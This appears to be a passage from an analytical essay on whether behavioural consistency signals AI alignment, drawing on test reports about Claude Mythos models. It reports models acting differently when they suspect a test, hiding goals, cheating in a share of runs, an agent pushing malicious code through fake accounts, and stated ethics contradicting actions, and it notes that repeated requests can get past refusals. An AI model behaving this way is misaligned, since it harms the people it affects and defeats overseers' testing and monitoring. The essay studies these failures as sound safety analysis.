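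It is even harder to draw conclusions about hidden goals. Hägele and colleagues can measure bias only on tasks with a known target, such as the right option or a working program. A model that deliberately behaved well on such tasks and pursued a different goal later would show neither bias nor variance in the experiment. The critical post faults the paper for basically assuming that no such model exists.

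The paper's defender reasonably replies that a system very good at pursuing the wrong goal has little reason to act at random, so its failures should be alike. Erratic failures therefore count against the idea that a model is such a system. The defender regards this as extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI, which seems about right.

### Whether an aligned system must be consistent

The case for making consistency part of alignment can be set out in three steps:

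1. To call a system aligned is to say how it will act, including in cases that nobody has seen yet.
2. Nobody can say this of a system that acts acceptably in one run and unacceptably in the next.
3. So an aligned system must be consistent.

AISI (2026) supports the first step by describing alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including whether it respects the limits it has been given. Someone who defines alignment by a system's goals might instead call the AI that gets distracted from the power plant aligned but incompetent. This is partly a dispute about a word, since the meltdown is the same on either definition. But the definitions suggest different remedies. A developer who thinks the AI's goal is fine will work on its concentration, while one who thinks the goal is wrong will want to change it.

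The second step is true, but the conclusion is too strong. A model can refuse a dangerous request politely in one run and bluntly in another, and both refusals are acceptable. A hospital may even want a system to choose at random between two patients with equal claims to a kidney. The first two steps imply only that the system must never go from acceptable decisions to unacceptable ones.

When only one decision is acceptable, a system that is always right will also be consistent. Its consistency follows from its correctness, so alignment does not require consistency as a separate condition in these cases.

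A supporter of consistency can answer that no real system is always right, so people have to decide how far to rely on an imperfect one. If a model is right 99% of the time and always fails on the same kind of case, its users can learn not to give it those cases. If its failures are random, they have no set of cases they can safely give it. This is a good reason to want stable behaviour, but it depends on someone having found where the stable failures are.

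### Rare failures at scale

A small failure rate can still mean many failures. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of its runs would cheat in 8,000 runs out of a million.

Failures this rare are easy to miss. If the agent cheats at random, a company that tests it 100 times has a 45% chance of seeing no cheating. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need about three million runs without a failure.

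Long tasks make the problem worse. If an agent makes 100 decisions and each has a 0.1% chance of being unacceptable, the chance of at least one unacceptable decision is about 9.5%. A user who would accept a risk of one in a thousand might not accept one of nearly one in ten, particularly if the agent can't undo what it has done.

The harm each failure does also matters. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* discusses an earlier Mythos model that was Anthropic's best-aligned on every measure the company reported but, according to Anthropic, also posed the greatest alignment risk of any Claude model. It quotes the explanation that the model's reckless behaviours were "rare, but when they occur, extremely capable". Suppose one model makes a $100 mistake in 5% of runs and another makes a $1 million mistake in 0.01% of runs. The second would score better for consistency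 because it behaves as intended far more often, but its expected cost is $100 a run, compared with $5 for the first.

Refusals can vary too. In another AISI test, researchers told models to get around the restrictions of a simulated environment. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of rounds. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, so the released model would probably behave differently.

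The implications for safety depend on why the refusals varied. If the model had a 64% chance of refusing each time it received a request, a user who sent the same request five times would have an 89% chance of getting past the refusal at least once. If it always refused some kinds of request and never refused others, asking again would achieve nothing. Both patterns could produce the same overall rate, so a tester has to repeat each request many times and report the results for each one separately, as with the families of easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*.

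### A wrong goal that passes every repetition test

The most serious objection to treating consistency as a sign of alignment is that a system can consistently pursue the wrong goal. Suppose a company tells a customer service model to resolve complaints fairly, but the model has learned to minimise refunds. It refuses every valid claim for a refund above $50, no matter how often the customer asks or how they word the request. The company could run each claim a thousand times and find no variation. A model that resolves 98% of complaints fairly and makes random errors on the rest would do worse on this consistency test.

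Consistency can also make a bad goal more dangerous. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten steps and works only if the agent sticks to it at every step. If the agent has a 50% chance of doing so at each step, the plan succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. The same improvement would help an agent with a good goal finish far more of its work.

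Some critics found the Hot Mess paper too reassuring. Commenters on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* pointed out that AI companies are trying hard to keep models on course through long tasks, since customers want agents that can finish a project. Even if today's agents are too erratic to carry out a bad plan, developers have a commercial reason to make them less erratic. They should check what goals an agent consistently pursues before they make it steadier, just as they should fix stable faults before they apply consistency training.

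Erratic behaviour is not a safeguard against misalignment. An agent that abandons a harmful plan halfway may already have done some of the harm, and a plan that fails on most attempts needs to succeed only once. Erratic behaviour also disrupts good plans. Still, because consistency helps a system carry out harmful plans as well as good ones, an increase in consistency is good news only if there is already some reason to trust the system's goals.

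### Behaviour in tests and in real use

A repetition test compares one test run with another, but people who rely on an AI system need to know whether it will behave in use as it did in testing. A model could act perfectly in 1,000 test runs and badly as soon as it handles real cases, and its consistency across the tests would still be 100%.

This worry is more practical now that models often recognise tests. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of rounds in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* puts the figure at about 29% of transcripts for an earlier Mythos model, but the two figures come from different measurements, so they don't show how fast this is increasing.

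A model whose output mentions that it might be in a test doesn't necessarily act differently as a result, but testers can't easily check this when nearly every round contains such a mention. If 960 of 1,000 rounds include one, only 40 show how the model acts without one. Suppose it misbehaves in 10 of the 960 rounds and 4 of the 40. The overall rate is 1.4%, but the rate in the 40 rounds is 10%. If real use is more like those 40 rounds, the overall rate is too low by a factor of about seven. The 10% would also be a very uncertain estimate, since it rests on only four cases.

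After the July incident, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers tested them in similar situations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of being tested. Both explanations predict good behaviour in the test but differ about behaviour outside it, so repeating the test would not settle the disagreement. Testers would need situations that models can't distinguish from real work, or records of what the models do in real work.

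A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often used invalid arguments to conclude that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, as it had in the original incident, when those people were real. A model that behaves well only when it believes the consequences are real is therefore unsafe whenever it mistakes real people for simulated ones. The remedy in this case would be for the model to respect the same limits whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

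If tests before release can't settle how a model will act, people have to monitor it in use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, note that developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, and describe a common precaution, having one language model review another's actions and written reasoning. But they find that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. Monitoring therefore can't fully make up for the gap between how a model acts in tests and how it acts in use.

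### What a model says and what it does

Asking a model what it would do would be an easier way to check its alignment, but this only works if the model's answers match its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues found that they often didn't. Mythos 5 frequently carried out attacks in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed similar results.

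A repetition test can miss a contradiction between what a model says and what it does. Suppose a model calls an action harmful in all 50 conversations about it, and takes that action in all 50 runs of a task. Its answers and its actions are each perfectly consistent, so the contradiction appears only when someone compares the two. Similarly, the medical models that Yamin and colleagues studied made fairly consistent decisions but had trouble describing the trade-offs behind them.

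Such a gap could have several causes. The model may have learned to give acceptable answers about harm without learning to act on them. It may recognise the harm when a question draws attention to it but overlook it in the middle of a long task. Or it may reach the right conclusion during the task and then find an excuse to set it aside, as the invalid arguments about simulated people suggest. A reminder just before the action would help if the model had overlooked the harm, but otherwise might only produce another excuse.

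As with a model's stated rules, a developer could also close this gap by changing the model's answers instead of its actions, training it to say that it is willing to harm people. That model would at least be easier to catch, since one honest answer would be enough to keep it away from important work. A model that gives good answers but doesn't act on them is harder to deal with, because every interview makes it look safer than it is.

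For this reason, testers should give more weight to what a model does than to how it explains itself. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.
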